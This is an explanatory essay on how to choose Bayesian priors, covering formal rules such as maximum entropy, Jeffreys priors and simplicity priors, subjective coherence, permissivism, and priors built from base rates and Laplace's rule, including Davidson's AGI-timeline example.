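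Kass and Wasserman describe two further problems, both from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. The first is that maximising entropy can conflict with Bayes' rule. If we know only that a die's average is 3.5, maximising entropy gives every face a probability of 1/6. If we then learn that the latest throw was odd, Bayes' rule gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each. But if we treat "the throw was odd" as another fact and maximise entropy again, we get about 22%, 32% and 47%, because the average still has to be 3.5. A defender could say that the average described throws in general and no longer applies to a throw we know was odd. This is reasonable, but then someone has to decide which facts still apply before using the rule.

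The other problem is that maximum entropy, like indifference, depends on the list of possibilities. Suppose someone looking at a die on a table can see the top and one or two sides, and records the top number and whether the visible sides add up to less than, exactly or more than that number. There are 14 possible results. Only one has a 1 on top, since the sides always add up to more than 1, but three have a 6 on top. Maximum entropy gives each result a probability of 1/14, so a 6 is three times as probable as a 1. For a continuous quantity, such as the side length of a cube, the user also has to supply a starting distribution to measure entropy against. Kass and Wasserman call this rather circular, because choosing that distribution is almost as hard as choosing a prior.

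Jaynes was untroubled by wrong predictions, since they can reveal a missing constraint. Around 1900, calculations that amounted to maximising entropy gave the wrong heat capacities for real materials. Physicists concluded that some constraint was missing, and it turned out that energy comes in discrete levels. They discovered the error only because they could measure heat capacities. When a claim is hard to test, a missing constraint can go unnoticed.

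### Jeffreys priors and reference priors

In 1946 the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that avoids the cube factory's problem with side and volume. It makes the prior for an unknown quantity θ proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, I(θ):

prior(θ) ∝ √I(θ)

Fisher information measures how well the data can distinguish a value of θ from values close to it. Suppose θ is the success rate in a series of trials. In 100 trials, the observed rate will typically be off by 5 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, but by only 1 point if the true rate is 1%. The data distinguish nearby values better near 0% and 100%, so Jeffreys's rule puts more weight there. The prior is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which gives success rates below 10% a probability of about 20%, compared with 10% under a uniform prior.

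Jeffreys's rule gives consistent answers however one describes the unknown quantity, but it requires a statistical model, which specifies how probable each possible observation is for each value of θ. In the cube factory example, the prior for the cube's size therefore depends on the measuring instrument. Suppose an inspector will measure the cube's side with a ruler whose typical error is the same for every cube. The rule then gives the side a uniform prior, and the probability of a side of at most 1 cm is 1/2, even if the inspector does all the calculations in terms of volume. If the inspector will instead weigh the cube on scales with a constant typical error, the rule gives the volume a uniform prior, and the probability is 1/8.

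Bernardo (2005), in *Reference Analysis*, sets out a more general method. It chooses the prior from which the posterior is expected to move furthest as the experiment is repeated indefinitely. This reference prior is "least informative" in the sense that it leaves the most to learn. For a single unknown quantity in a well-behaved model, it is usually Jeffreys's prior. For a finite list of possibilities, it assigns equal probabilities, so the result again depends on how the list is written.

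A prior is therefore least informative only relative to a particular experiment and a particular question. Berger (2004), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, notes that in a model with an unknown average and an unknown spread, the reference prior for someone interested in the average differs from the one for someone interested in the average divided by the spread. He argues that objectivity always needs a frame of reference, which has to include both the model and the goal.

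Even for a simple success rate, different formal rules disagree. Jaynes's symmetry argument gives a prior proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is concentrated even more heavily at the ends than Jeffreys's. These are the probabilities of success on the next trial:

| Prior | After one success in one trial | After no successes in ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Laplace's rule of succession) | 67% | 8.3% |
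| Jeffreys | 75% | 4.5% |
| Jaynes | almost 100% | almost 0% |

Jaynes defended his prior with the example of an unlabelled jar of chemicals. If one small sample dissolves in water, a chemist will conclude that the rest will too, rather than give the next sample a 67% chance of dissolving, as the uniform prior would. He thought the uniform prior was right for people who already know that success and failure are both physically possible, and that his own was right for people who don't know that.

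Freitas-Groff's formula for harmless inventions is the one in the Jeffreys row. For ten inventions without an extinction, a uniform prior would instead give 8.3%, and Jaynes's prior would give almost zero. By Jaynes's account, the choice between the uniform prior and his depends on whether we already know that an invention could cause human extinction, which is a large part of what people disagree about.

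Under Jeffreys's rule, the estimate also depends on when the experimenter planned to stop. Suppose 3 of 12 trials succeed. The estimated success rate is 26.9% if the plan was to run 12 trials, but 24.0% if the plan was to stop at the third success, even though the trials went the same way. Many statisticians object to this in principle. Berger replies that such differences tend to be extremely minor in practice, and the difference here is small.

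### Simplicity priors

Another kind of rule gives simpler hypotheses a higher prior. The most general version follows an idea that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Write each hypothesis as a computer program that generates its predictions, and find the shortest program that does this. If that program is L bits long, then:

weight of the hypothesis = 2^(−L)

Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that takes 10 more bits to write gets about a thousandth of the weight. The weight 2^(−L) is the chance of producing a given L-bit program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The programs must be written so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. Dividing each weight by that total turns the weights into probabilities.

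The rule is appealing because it covers every hypothesis a computer can express, including ones nobody has thought of yet. But no general procedure can find the shortest program for every hypothesis, so people have to estimate its length, L.

The statistician Jorma Rissanen used code lengths in a similar way to build a prior for an unknown whole number. His prior gives 35% to the number 1, 17% to 2, 7% to 3 and 4% to 4. Nearly two thirds of the probability is on the first four numbers, which would be odd if the unknown number were the population of a city. Kass and Wasserman also find it unclear why the length of a code should determine a prior.

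Program length depends on the programming language. The usual defence is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose languages, A and B, there is a constant c such that the shortest program for any hypothesis differs in length by at most c bits between them. The proof uses an interpreter, written in A, that runs programs written in B. Putting the interpreter in front of any B program turns it into an A program, so the shortest A program is longer than the shortest B program by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, so c can be the length of the longer interpreter.

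A difference of c bits matters little to the total length of a very long program, but it changes a hypothesis's prior weight by a factor of 2^c, because the length is in the exponent. If a hypothesis takes 20 bits in one language and 30 in the other, its weight is about one in a million in the first and one in a billion in the second. With c = 100, the theorem allows the weights to differ by a factor of about 10^30. The odds between two rival hypotheses can change even more, by a factor of up to 2^(2c), because a change of language can make one program longer and the other shorter.

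The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" shows how this can happen. Something is "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. In English, "all emeralds are green" is simpler than "all emeralds are grue". In a language where "grue" is a basic word and "green" is defined in terms of it, the second is simpler. Most people would call that language unnatural, and they may be right, but the theorem doesn't provide a reason to prefer English. Choosing the language with the shortest interpreter doesn't avoid the problem, because an interpreter's length depends on the language it is written in.

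### Is a convention still worth having?

Each of these rules replaces the choice of a prior with another choice. Indifference and maximum entropy need a partition, which is a list of the possibilities. Jeffreys and reference priors need a model, and simplicity priors need a language. Scientists who study a familiar experiment often agree on these inputs, so the rule spares them from arguing about the prior. People who disagree about a claim with no reference class can usually continue the same disagreement by proposing different partitions or models.

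Many objective Bayesians (statisticians who favour formal rules for priors) accept much of this. Jeffreys himself changed his mind. In 1931 he wrote that anyone who assigns a probability different from the one the data support "is simply wrong". By 1955 he thought that there might be many equally good methods, and that scientists could choose one by international agreement, as they do with units of measurement. When the statistician L. J. Savage said that nobody had managed to define "know nothing", Jeffreys questioned whether a definition was needed.

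Bernardo likewise presents reference priors as standards for scientific communication, and says they don't describe anyone's beliefs. He borrows a comparison with juries, where courts choose people who have no connection with the case so that the testimony will outweigh what they already thought.

Berger adds that the alternative, asking experts for priors, is often worse. In a study of cars' fuel economy with about 3,000 unknown quantities, his team asked engineers for priors on those with effectively no data. Even after extensive training, the engineers found this enormously difficult, and different experts' initial ranges almost never overlapped. Formal priors can also perform well. Douglas Mossman, a psychiatrist, wanted a range for the probability that a patient who tests positive has the disease, when the base rate and the test's sensitivity and specificity were uncertain. Berger suggested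 Jeffreys priors for all three unknown rates. In one set of simulations, with samples of 20, the 95% ranges missed the true value 4.7% of the time, close to the intended 5%. A standard method missed it only 0.2% of the time, so its ranges were wider than necessary.

This is good evidence for a convention where there are data and an accepted model. The comparison with units is weaker, because a length in feet converts exactly into metres, but nothing converts the cube factory's 1/2 into its 1/8, and people who adopt different conventions will accept different bets about the same cube. Kass and Wasserman warn against trusting any default when the sample is small relative to the number of unknowns, which is often when people most want a rule.

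Bernardo's suggestion for using a reference prior avoids some of this difficulty, because nobody has to believe the prior. Researchers can publish two posteriors, one calculated from their own prior and one from the reference prior. If the two are far apart, readers can see that the conclusion depends heavily on the researchers' opinions. But both calculations need a model of how the evidence depends on the claim, and for many claims without a reference class, people disagree about the model too.

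## Is any coherent prior as good as any other?

Subjective Bayesians treat a prior as a personal opinion that only has to be coherent, so they don't expect a formula to supply it. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey argued for something close to this in 1926, and de Finetti reached a similar view independently. Both argued from the fact that someone whose betting prices are incoherent can be made to lose money whatever happens. In 1954 Savage supported the view without relying on betting losses. He proved that if someone's choices among gambles are consistent in certain ways, they choose as if they had a definite probability for each event and a definite utility, or value, for each outcome.

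In Savage's theory, probabilities are as personal as utilities. Morris (1995) asks why economists accepted personal utilities but usually gave everyone in their models the same prior. One likely reason is that nobody is mistaken in preferring tea to coffee, whereas someone who gives rain a 2% chance under a black sky seems to be making a mistake. If the 2% is coherent, subjectivists have to explain what the mistake is.

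### What coherence rules out

Take the question of life around Sirius again. Suppose someone gives 30% to life, 10% to "only microbes" and 10% to "something larger". Those are the only two kinds of life on the list, so their probabilities should add up to 30%. On de Finetti's definition, this person will buy or sell a bet on each claim at their own price. A bookmaker sells them a $100 bet on life for $30, then buys $100 bets on microbes and on something larger from them for $10 each. This is what the person gains or loses:

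| | Only microbes | Something larger | No life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought the bet on life for $30 | +$70 | +$70 | −$30 |
| Sold the bet on microbes for $10 | −$90 | +$10 | +$10 |
| Sold the bet on something larger for $10 | +$10 | −$90 | +$10 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |

The person loses $10 whatever is orbiting Sirius. They could refuse to bet, but defenders of the argument usually reply that the loss is only a result of the real fault, which is putting two prices, $30 and $20, on the same thing. The argument also assumes that people have a single price at which they would both buy and sell, which is one reason some philosophers prefer a range of probabilities.

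The person can make the probabilities coherent either by lowering the probability of life to 20% or by raising the other two probabilities until they add up to 30%.

Some very strange opinions are coherent. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson mentions someone with a strong conviction that fleas sing. Suppose this person gives it a probability of 99%. That is coherent as long as they give 1% to the denial and adjust their related opinions to fit. Suppose a biologist then points a microphone at some fleas and hears nothing. If silence is fifty times more probable when fleas don't sing, the odds fall from 99:1 to 99:50, and the probability falls to 66%. But if the believer already thought that fleas fall silent near microphones, silence was equally probable either way, and the believer can coherently stay at 99%.

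### Open minds and known chances

Most Bayesians want to rule out more than incoherent priors. A fairly mild extra rule is never to give a claim a probability of 0 or 1 while its truth is an open question. The statistician Dennis Lindley named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0 can never learn from evidence that they were wrong, because the claim's odds are also 0, and multiplying 0 by a likelihood ratio always gives 0.

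The main objection to the rule that every possible answer must get a probability above 0 is that some questions have too many possible answers. If a dart can land on any point of a line, at most ten points can have a probability of 10% or more, at most a hundred can have 1% or more, and so on, so nearly all the points must get 0. Yet the dart will land on one of them. This matters less for a yes-or-no question, but there the rule excludes very little. It allows a prior of 1 in 10^30, and someone who starts there needs ten independent pieces of evidence, each a thousand times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, to reach 50%.

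Another rule, which the philosopher David Lewis called the Principal Principle, is to set your probabilities equal to any chances you know. Someone who knows that a coin is fair, and hasn't seen how it landed, should give heads 50%. If they give it 90%, they will pay $90 for a bet that returns $100 on heads, and lose $40 per bet on average. Coherence allows the 90%, because the coin may land heads and so the loss isn't certain.

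De Finetti would have objected that there are no objective chances to match, only opinions. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) distinguishes radical subjective Bayesians, who accept coherence but reject Lewis's rule, from moderate ones, who accept Lewis's rule but reject indifference. It disputes an argument by Hawthorne and colleagues that the moderate position is inconsistent because matching known chances commits people to indifference. But Lewis's rule rarely applies to claims without a reference class, because the relevant chances, such as the chance of life around Sirius, are usually unknown.

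### Giving serious hypotheses a chance

The physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony proposed a stronger rule as part of a view he called tempered personalism. In *Vindication*, a reply to the philosopher Paul Teller, he calls it a "tempering condition" and says that any seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior high enough that the investigation could end with its acceptance.

How high the prior must be depends on the investigation. Suppose scientists accept a hypothesis once its probability reaches 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, and their experiments could produce evidence with a likelihood ratio of up to 10,000. The hypothesis then needs prior odds of at least 19 to 10,000, which is a probability of about 0.2%. If its prior were 1 in 10^30, the experiments would be pointless because no result could lead the scientists to accept it.

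Shimony's argument for the condition is practical. If we want systematic knowledge of the world, we gain nothing by refusing to consider people's best guesses, and we may miss out on that knowledge.

Teller accepted the condition but objected to this defence of it. He complained that Shimony hadn't said what makes a proposal serious. Shimony answered that a serious proposal is one made in circumstances that have led to good hypotheses in the past. An outsider without credentials would count if they met scientific standards. Teller also thought that only the history of science could show whether serious proposals are closer to the truth than other hypotheses. Shimony conceded that he had separated the practical argument too sharply from the historical evidence. But scientific laws go beyond any finite set of data, so inferring Teller's conclusion from past successes requires an enormous extrapolation.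 Shimony thought Teller would need a practical argument to justify that step too.

This seems a reasonable defence of the condition where experiments can decide the question, but it works badly for claims that are hard to test. If the best evidence anyone expects has a likelihood ratio of 10, a hypothesis needs a prior of about 66% to have any chance of reaching 95%, and two rival hypotheses can't both have a prior that high.

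### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

Shimony's condition applies to hypotheses that someone has proposed. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* explains that his approach starts with a limited list and expands it as new hypotheses appear. But if the probabilities of the listed hypotheses already add up to 100%, none is left for a new one.

In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted for a solar system of seven planets. Willard-Kyle (2016), in *Do Great Minds Really Think Alike?*, repeats the story as an example of inference to the best explanation. The story also shows the danger of considering too few hypotheses. Someone who had considered only "Newton is right and there are seven planets" and "Newton is wrong" would have had to conclude that Newton was wrong. The astronomers Adams and Leverrier instead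 suggested an eighth planet, and observers soon found Neptune.

The usual remedy is to reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "something else". For example, someone might give theory A 50%, theory B 30% and the catch-all 20%. When a new theory comes along, they split the 20% between it and a smaller catch-all, leaving the ratio of A to B at 5 to 3.

Nobody knows how probable any piece of evidence is under the catch-all hypothesis that "something else" is true. Suppose the catch-all starts at 20%, and an experiment gives a result that had a probability of 1% under theory A and 0.1% under theory B. If the result had a probability of 50% under the catch-all, the catch-all rises to 95%. If it had a probability of 0.1%, the catch-all falls to about 4%. The initial 20% is also a guess. The comparison between A and B is much safer, because the result multiplies the odds of A against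 B by ten whatever anyone assumes about the catch-all.

### Can the same evidence justify different numbers?

Two people can follow all these rules and still give different probabilities on the same evidence. Philosophers who accept **uniqueness** think a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to a claim, so at least one of the two must be irrational. **Permissivists** think both can sometimes be rational.

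Everyday cases tend to favour permissivism. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, describes a case in which someone has left dirty dishes on the counter and a few clues point to Anne. It would be odd to say that only one exact probability of Anne's guilt is rational. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, asks what could make one exact probability right for the claim that there are more than three hundred elephants.

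A defender of uniqueness can reply that people rarely have exactly the same evidence, because their life experiences differ. This surely explains some disagreements, but Schoenfield doubts that it explains why palaeontologists who have read the same papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. If small differences in experience counted as relevant evidence, a philosopher who had visited more grocery stores in Ohio might have evidence about dinosaurs that the palaeontologists lacked.

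The philosopher Roger White argues that permissivism, the view that the same evidence can permit different probabilities, makes the choice between them arbitrary. Suppose the evidence permits both 20% and 60% for some claim. Someone could arrive at one of these numbers by studying the evidence, or by randomly taking one of two pills, one that makes them 20% confident and one that makes them 60% confident. Both methods guarantee a probability the evidence permits, so a permissivist seems to have no reason to prefer studying the evidence, which can't be right. The choice also has practical consequences. If a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true is trading at 40 cents, someone at 60% should buy it and someone at 20% should sell it.

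Permissivists usually reply that people assess evidence by different standards. Ye (2019) lists several things permissivists allow to vary, including background beliefs, goals and how people weigh the virtues of a theory. Willard-Kyle concentrates on those virtues, such as simplicity and how much a theory explains. He compares choosing a theory to choosing the best road to a city when one road is quick and another is easy. The quick road is best for a traveller in a hurry and the easy road is best for one with a cramped leg, but he thinks no road is best for everyone. Similarly, someone who cares most about simplicity may rationally accept one theory while someone who cares more about explanatory reach accepts its rival.

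This gives permissivists a reason to refuse the pills. Someone with definite standards expects those standards to lead to the truth more often than the alternatives. A random pill may give them a number their standards reject, or replace their standards with ones they now consider less reliable. As for why they trust their own standards, Schoenfield says nobody, including a defender of uniqueness, can justify their basic standards without relying on them.

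Simpson thinks this moves the arbitrariness from beliefs to standards. He proposes instead that different standards can suit people with different abilities. For example, someone who is good with statistics but poor at judging character might get closer to the truth by giving less weight to how honest a witness seems. This permissivism is more demanding because it gives people a reason for using their standards beyond the fact that they have them.

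Permissivism needs a limit of this kind. Solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists, is extremely simple, and Willard-Kyle accepts that believing it would be rational for someone who valued simplicity enough, though he adds that this person would still be wrong and deluded. That may be a fair use of "rational", but it means a rational prior can be as bad as the flea believer's 99%. The permissivists are much more convincing about exact numbers. Few people would call someone irrational for saying 65% instead of 70% about Anne, but a gap between 1% and 99% needs explaining.

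### Where did the prior come from?

Hanson imagines someone with an odd belief about fleas who learns that it came from an experiment in which scientists altered people's brains to give them such beliefs. Most of us would think it irrational to keep the belief after learning this. Hanson then asks why it's any better to be more optimistic than your sister because of a random draw of genes.

To make this precise, he gives each person a "pre-prior", which is their probability for a claim before they know which priors they and everyone else will get. His condition, which he calls pre-rationality, is:

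pre-prior(claim, given everyone's actual priors) = person's own prior(claim)

In other words, your prior should be the one you would reach if you counted the way people got their priors as evidence. His main example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Call them Ruth and Paul, and suppose Ruth's prior is 80% and Paul's is 30%.

1. Given the priors they actually have, Ruth's pre-prior for an infinite universe must be 80%.
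2. If nature had switched their priors, Ruth's prior would be 30%. By the same condition, her pre-prior given the switch must be 30%.
3. Suppose Ruth thinks that the switch was just as likely to happen whatever the size of the universe. Then whether it happened is no evidence about the universe, and the two numbers must be equal.
4. They aren't equal, so Ruth can't accept both the condition and the assumption in step 3 while disagreeing with Paul.

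Ruth could say that the process that produced her prior tracked the truth, but that is a strong claim. The odds of an infinite universe would be 4 to 1 given the actual priors and 3 to 7 given the switch, so who got which prior would have to be evidence with a strength of about 9 to 1. Even if there is a gene for optimism, Mendel's rules don't make children more likely to inherit it when optimism is justified. There is also little reason to think that some children are better than others at copying the more accurate adults around them. So if Ruth and Paul both accept the condition and the ordinary account of how people come to differ, they must have the same prior.

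The derivation is only a few lines long, so any dispute must be about its premises. The most doubtful premise is the pre-rationality condition. Nobody has held a pre-prior, and whatever Ruth knows about genetics she learned long after birth. Hanson addresses the second problem by adding the same background knowledge to both sides of the equation. But someone can be coherent in the ordinary sense and still reject the condition. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls the argument interesting but "not clearly right".

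Schoenfield gives a reason to resist it. She considers someone from a religious community who learns that, if they had grown up elsewhere, they would have rejected the same arguments and become an atheist. If the evidence permits both views, either upbringing would have led this person to a rational belief. The case differs from solving a logic problem and then learning that your coffee may have been drugged, because the drug would have impaired your reasoning. She argues that a rule strict enough to make the believer give up their faith would make people give up their beliefs in every permissive case. Her argument defends the believer against a charge of irrationality, but it doesn't help someone who wants an accurate prior, because a rational belief can still be false.

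Hanson also relies on people agreeing about the origins of their priors. The flea believer could insist that the scientists' machine works only in worlds where fleas sing. This would be a bizarre pre-prior, but it would satisfy Hanson's condition.

Finally, Ruth and Paul have the same information, which real people almost never do. If Ruth's 80% reflects years of work on a related problem, Hanson would count that as information, and the argument would give her no reason to move to Paul's number. The argument also doesn't determine which number they should agree on, so it doesn't rule out a 99% prior for singing fleas if both people hold it.

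By this argument, anyone who says "that's just my prior" has to explain why their starting point should be more accurate than someone else's. Better evidence or a better track record would be a good explanation, so the argument doesn't show that disagreement is always irrational.

### Criticising a coherent prior

Someone who calls their prior coherent has usually checked only a few of their opinions. Suppose the flea believer is asked whether fleas have any way of making a sound, and says 40%. Fleas can't sing without one, so the 99% was already inconsistent with this person's other beliefs. They could restore coherence by raising the 40% or by lowering the 99%. People are often much surer of one judgment than the other, and asking about related claims is a good way to find out which.

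A coherent prior can also fail to reflect facts that the person knows. Someone who knows that 1 in 1,000 people has an infection, and nothing else about a stranger drawn at random, can coherently give that stranger a 10% chance of having it. A positive result on the test described earlier would then raise the probability to 84%, instead of the 4.5% that follows from a prior of 1 in 1,000. Radical subjectivists can't call the 10% prior irrational, because they don't require people to match their probabilities to known chances, as most patients would want their doctor to do.

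Even Ramsey didn't think consistency was enough. He thought we should also judge the habits that produce people's opinions by how well those habits work. If someone habitually concludes that yellow toadstools are unwholesome, their best degree of belief is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. The same test applies to the probabilities people assign. If someone has given 90% to fifty claims about animal behaviour and only thirty were true, they have in effect been paying $90 for bets that return $100 if they win and are worth about $60. They can coherently give the next claim 90% too, but they should be able to say what makes it different. This test still requires deciding which earlier judgments were similar enough to count, which is another choice of reference class.

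## How can a prior be built from background knowledge?

Ramsey judged a habit of forming opinions by how often it leads to true ones, and we can use the same idea to set a prior for a new claim. Even if nobody has seen a case quite like it, we may know how often claims of the same broad kind turn out to be true, how long similar efforts took, or what would have to happen first.

### The success rate of a broad class

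A psychologist has no record of how often a new hypothesis has been true, but she can ask how often the hypotheses that psychologists test are true. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, estimated a median prior of about 9% for the hypotheses in 44 studies from three leading psychology journals.

Nobody has a list of which hypotheses are really true, so they worked backwards from bets. Other teams were about to repeat the 44 studies. Researchers got $100 each to trade contracts that paid $1 if the repeat confirmed the original result, so a price of 55 cents suggests that traders gave the repeat about a 55% chance. With round numbers for the quality of the studies, the calculation goes like this:

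1. Suppose a repeat succeeds 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5% of the time if it is false. A price of 55 cents then implies that the hypothesis has about a 59% chance of being true.
2. That 59% already counts the original study's positive result. If the original study had an 80% chance of a positive result for a true hypothesis and 5% for a false one, the result had a likelihood ratio of 16.
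3. Dividing the odds by 16 takes the original result back out, which leaves a prior of about 8%.

The priors ranged from 0.7% to 66%. The median probability rose to 56% after the original positive results, and to 98% for the hypotheses whose results were also replicated.

The answer depends a lot on step 2. If journals' preference for positive results, or researchers' freedom to choose among analyses, raised the chance of a false positive from 5% to 20%, the likelihood ratio would be only 4 and the prior would be 26%. The traders were also too optimistic. The average price was 55 cents, but only 16 of the 41 completed repeats (39%) succeeded. Using 39% in the original calculation gives a prior of 4%. So the method supports a rough estimate, something like "probably well under a half", rather than a precise 9%.

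The figure is also a prior for a particular kind of hypothesis. Dreber and colleagues suggest that it may be low because top journals tend to publish surprising findings, so someone testing a fairly obvious idea should start higher. How much higher depends on the reference class, so the problem of choosing one remains.

Researchers seem to know something about which published findings are sound. The market price was on the right side of 50% for 29 of the 41 repeats, and *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) found useful information in both markets and surveys after pooling forecasts for 103 findings. But in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, researchers bet on 22 hypotheses that were about to be tested with new experimental designs, and neither the market nor a survey did well. Their position was closer to that of someone who needs a prior, because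 they had no earlier run of the same experiment to go on.

### Counting failed attempts

When people have tried something many times and it has never worked, the observed success rate is zero, as it was for Freitas-Groff's harmless inventions. Laplace's rule of succession is the classic way to get a better estimate. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

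We can derive the rule without calculus. We draw a random number between 0 and 1 and call it the bar. For each trial, we draw another, and the trial succeeds if its number is below the bar. If the bar is at 0.3, each trial has a 30% chance of success, so the bar represents the unknown chance.

1. After n failures, every trial's number is above the bar. The bar is therefore the lowest of n + 1 numbers.
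2. The next trial's number is equally likely to take any of the n + 2 places in the new ranking.
3. The next trial succeeds only if its number is below the bar, which means taking the lowest place. The chance of that is 1/(n + 2).

If s of the n trials succeeded, there are s + 1 places below the bar, so the chance that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace's example was the sunrise. Someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last three days should give it a 4 in 5 chance of rising tomorrow.

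The ranking also gives the chance of at least one success in the next m trials. All m fail only if the bar, already the lowest of n + 1 numbers, is still the lowest of n + m + 1. The probability of this is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the chance of at least one success is m/(n + m + 1).

Davidson (2021) tried this on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report from the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more money. The field of AI dates from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 people had tried for 64 years without success. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 16/81, or about 20%, that they will succeed in the 16 years to the end of 2036.

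Applied in 1956, the same rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Hardly any ambitious project succeeds that fast, and someone who starts out that optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 failures. The early predictions also depend on how one divides up time. For the same research, the chance of success within the first ten years is 83% if a trial is two years long and 99% if it is a month long.

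### Davidson's repair

Davidson kept the idea of repeated trials but let the user set four things that Laplace's rule fixes or leaves unexamined:

- **The first-trial probability** is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- **The number of virtual successes** controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule amounts to starting with two imaginary trials, one success and one failure. More imaginary trials make the starting estimate harder to move.
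- **The start time** determines which failures count. Nobody learns much about AGI from the fact that the Romans didn't build it.
- **The definition of a trial** could be a calendar year, or a given percentage increase in research effort or computing power.

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the user in effect starts with one imaginary success and N − 1 imaginary failures. After n real failures, the chance on the next trial is 1/(N + n). The chance that the next m trials all fail is

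(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1)

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, so

chance of success in the next m trials = m / (N − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. Here is what the formula gives for AGI, with a trial for each year since 1956:

| First-trial probability | Within the first ten years | In the next year, after 64 failures | In the next 16 years, after 64 failures |
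|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 91% | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 0.61% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 0.27% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.09% | 1.5% |

The last column agrees with Davidson's published figures. With a first-trial probability of 1/2, the 64 failures cut the yearly chance from 50% to 1.5%. With 1/300, they cut it only to 1/364, because 64 failures are no surprise to someone who expected AGI to take centuries. A low estimate for 2036 therefore has to come mainly from an initial belief that AGI was very hard, since the failures so far add fairly little.

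The repair also removes the problem with the length of a trial. If someone switches from years to months, the numbers of past and future trials are both multiplied by 12. If they also multiply N − 1 by 12, to keep the same expectation about how long the job takes, the fraction 16/379 becomes 192/4,548, which is still 4.2%.

### Where does the first-trial probability come from?

Davidson estimated the first-trial probability for AGI from several reference classes. The one he found most informative was ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successful examples, which took a median of 75 years. As a conservative estimate, he gave such a project a 25% chance of success in its first 100 years, which implies a first-trial probability of about 1/300. A more optimistic estimate of 50% within 50 years implies 1/50. Well-known mathematical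 conjectures had about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in any given year, but he doubted that they were much like AGI. He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a best guess of about 1/300.

So the number is a guess about how long this kind of project takes, converted into a chance for one year, and not really a forecast about 1956. People can easily confuse it with the final answer. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an otherwise clear guide to the method, gives his best guess for the first trial as 4%, which is the resulting probability for 2036. Starting from 4% would give about 15% for 2036.

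The most obvious objection to building a prior on a "first trial" is that attempts don't have a constant chance of success. The computers of 1956 were far too weak, so the real chance that year was close to zero. Davidson accepted that a constant chance was unrealistic. He compared his model with one in which researchers have to complete several steps in order, so that success is very unlikely at first and becomes more likely later. After about fifty years, the two models' chances for the next trial were within a factor of 2 of each other. But he had tested only a few models of this kind, and they all assumed that nobody knows how many steps remain, so someone who does know will get a different answer.

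The date of the first trial is also unclear. One could start counting in 2000, around when the computing power needed to run a human brain became affordable. This raises the estimate for 2036 from 20% to 43% with Laplace's 1/2, but only from 4.2% to 4.8% with 1/300, so the start date matters much less in the repaired version.

The definition of a trial matters more. If a trial is an increase in researcher-years instead of a calendar year, Davidson's central estimate rises from 4% to 8%, and if it is an increase in computing power, the estimate rises to 15%. Both inputs were growing quickly, so he expected many trials before 2036. He weighted the versions by judgment, gave AGI a 10% chance of being impossible, and arrived at 8%, with low and high estimates of 1% and 18%.

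A list of comparable projects drawn from successful fields leaves out the fields that failed. Davidson tried to adjust for this, but reviewers suggested less favorable comparisons for AGI, including immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. He called his own arguments for the first-trial probability fairly weak.

By design, the method does not account for how much progress has been made. In 2021 this was a reason to think its short-term estimates were too high, because AI systems were still far less capable than people at most things. Anyone using the method now would have to account for what AI systems have become able to do since, and that evidence could easily outweigh the prior. The 8% is best read as a 2021 example of how the method works. The method is probably most useful for a project with a clear start, a long run of failures and no good measure of how much is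 left to do.

### Breaking a claim into steps

A claim that is too unusual to have a success rate may have more familiar parts. Suppose someone says that a new theory of a disease will lead to an approved treatment by 2040. Researchers would have to find a compound, show that it works in animals, get it through three rounds of human trials, and win a regulator's approval. Drug developers have records for most of these six steps.

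The rule for combining steps is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and so on for more steps. If each of the six has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole claim has a 26% chance. At 90% each, it has a 53% chance. People are often surprised by how low the first figure is, because a story in which every step is likely sounds likely as a whole.

Extra detail can even make a claim sound more probable. *The prior distribution*, lecture notes from UC3M in Madrid, describes Federico, who is intelligent but rather boring and was good at maths in college. Many people think he is more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz. He can't be, because jazz players include all accountants who play jazz. Writing out the steps and multiplying their probabilities guards against this mistake.

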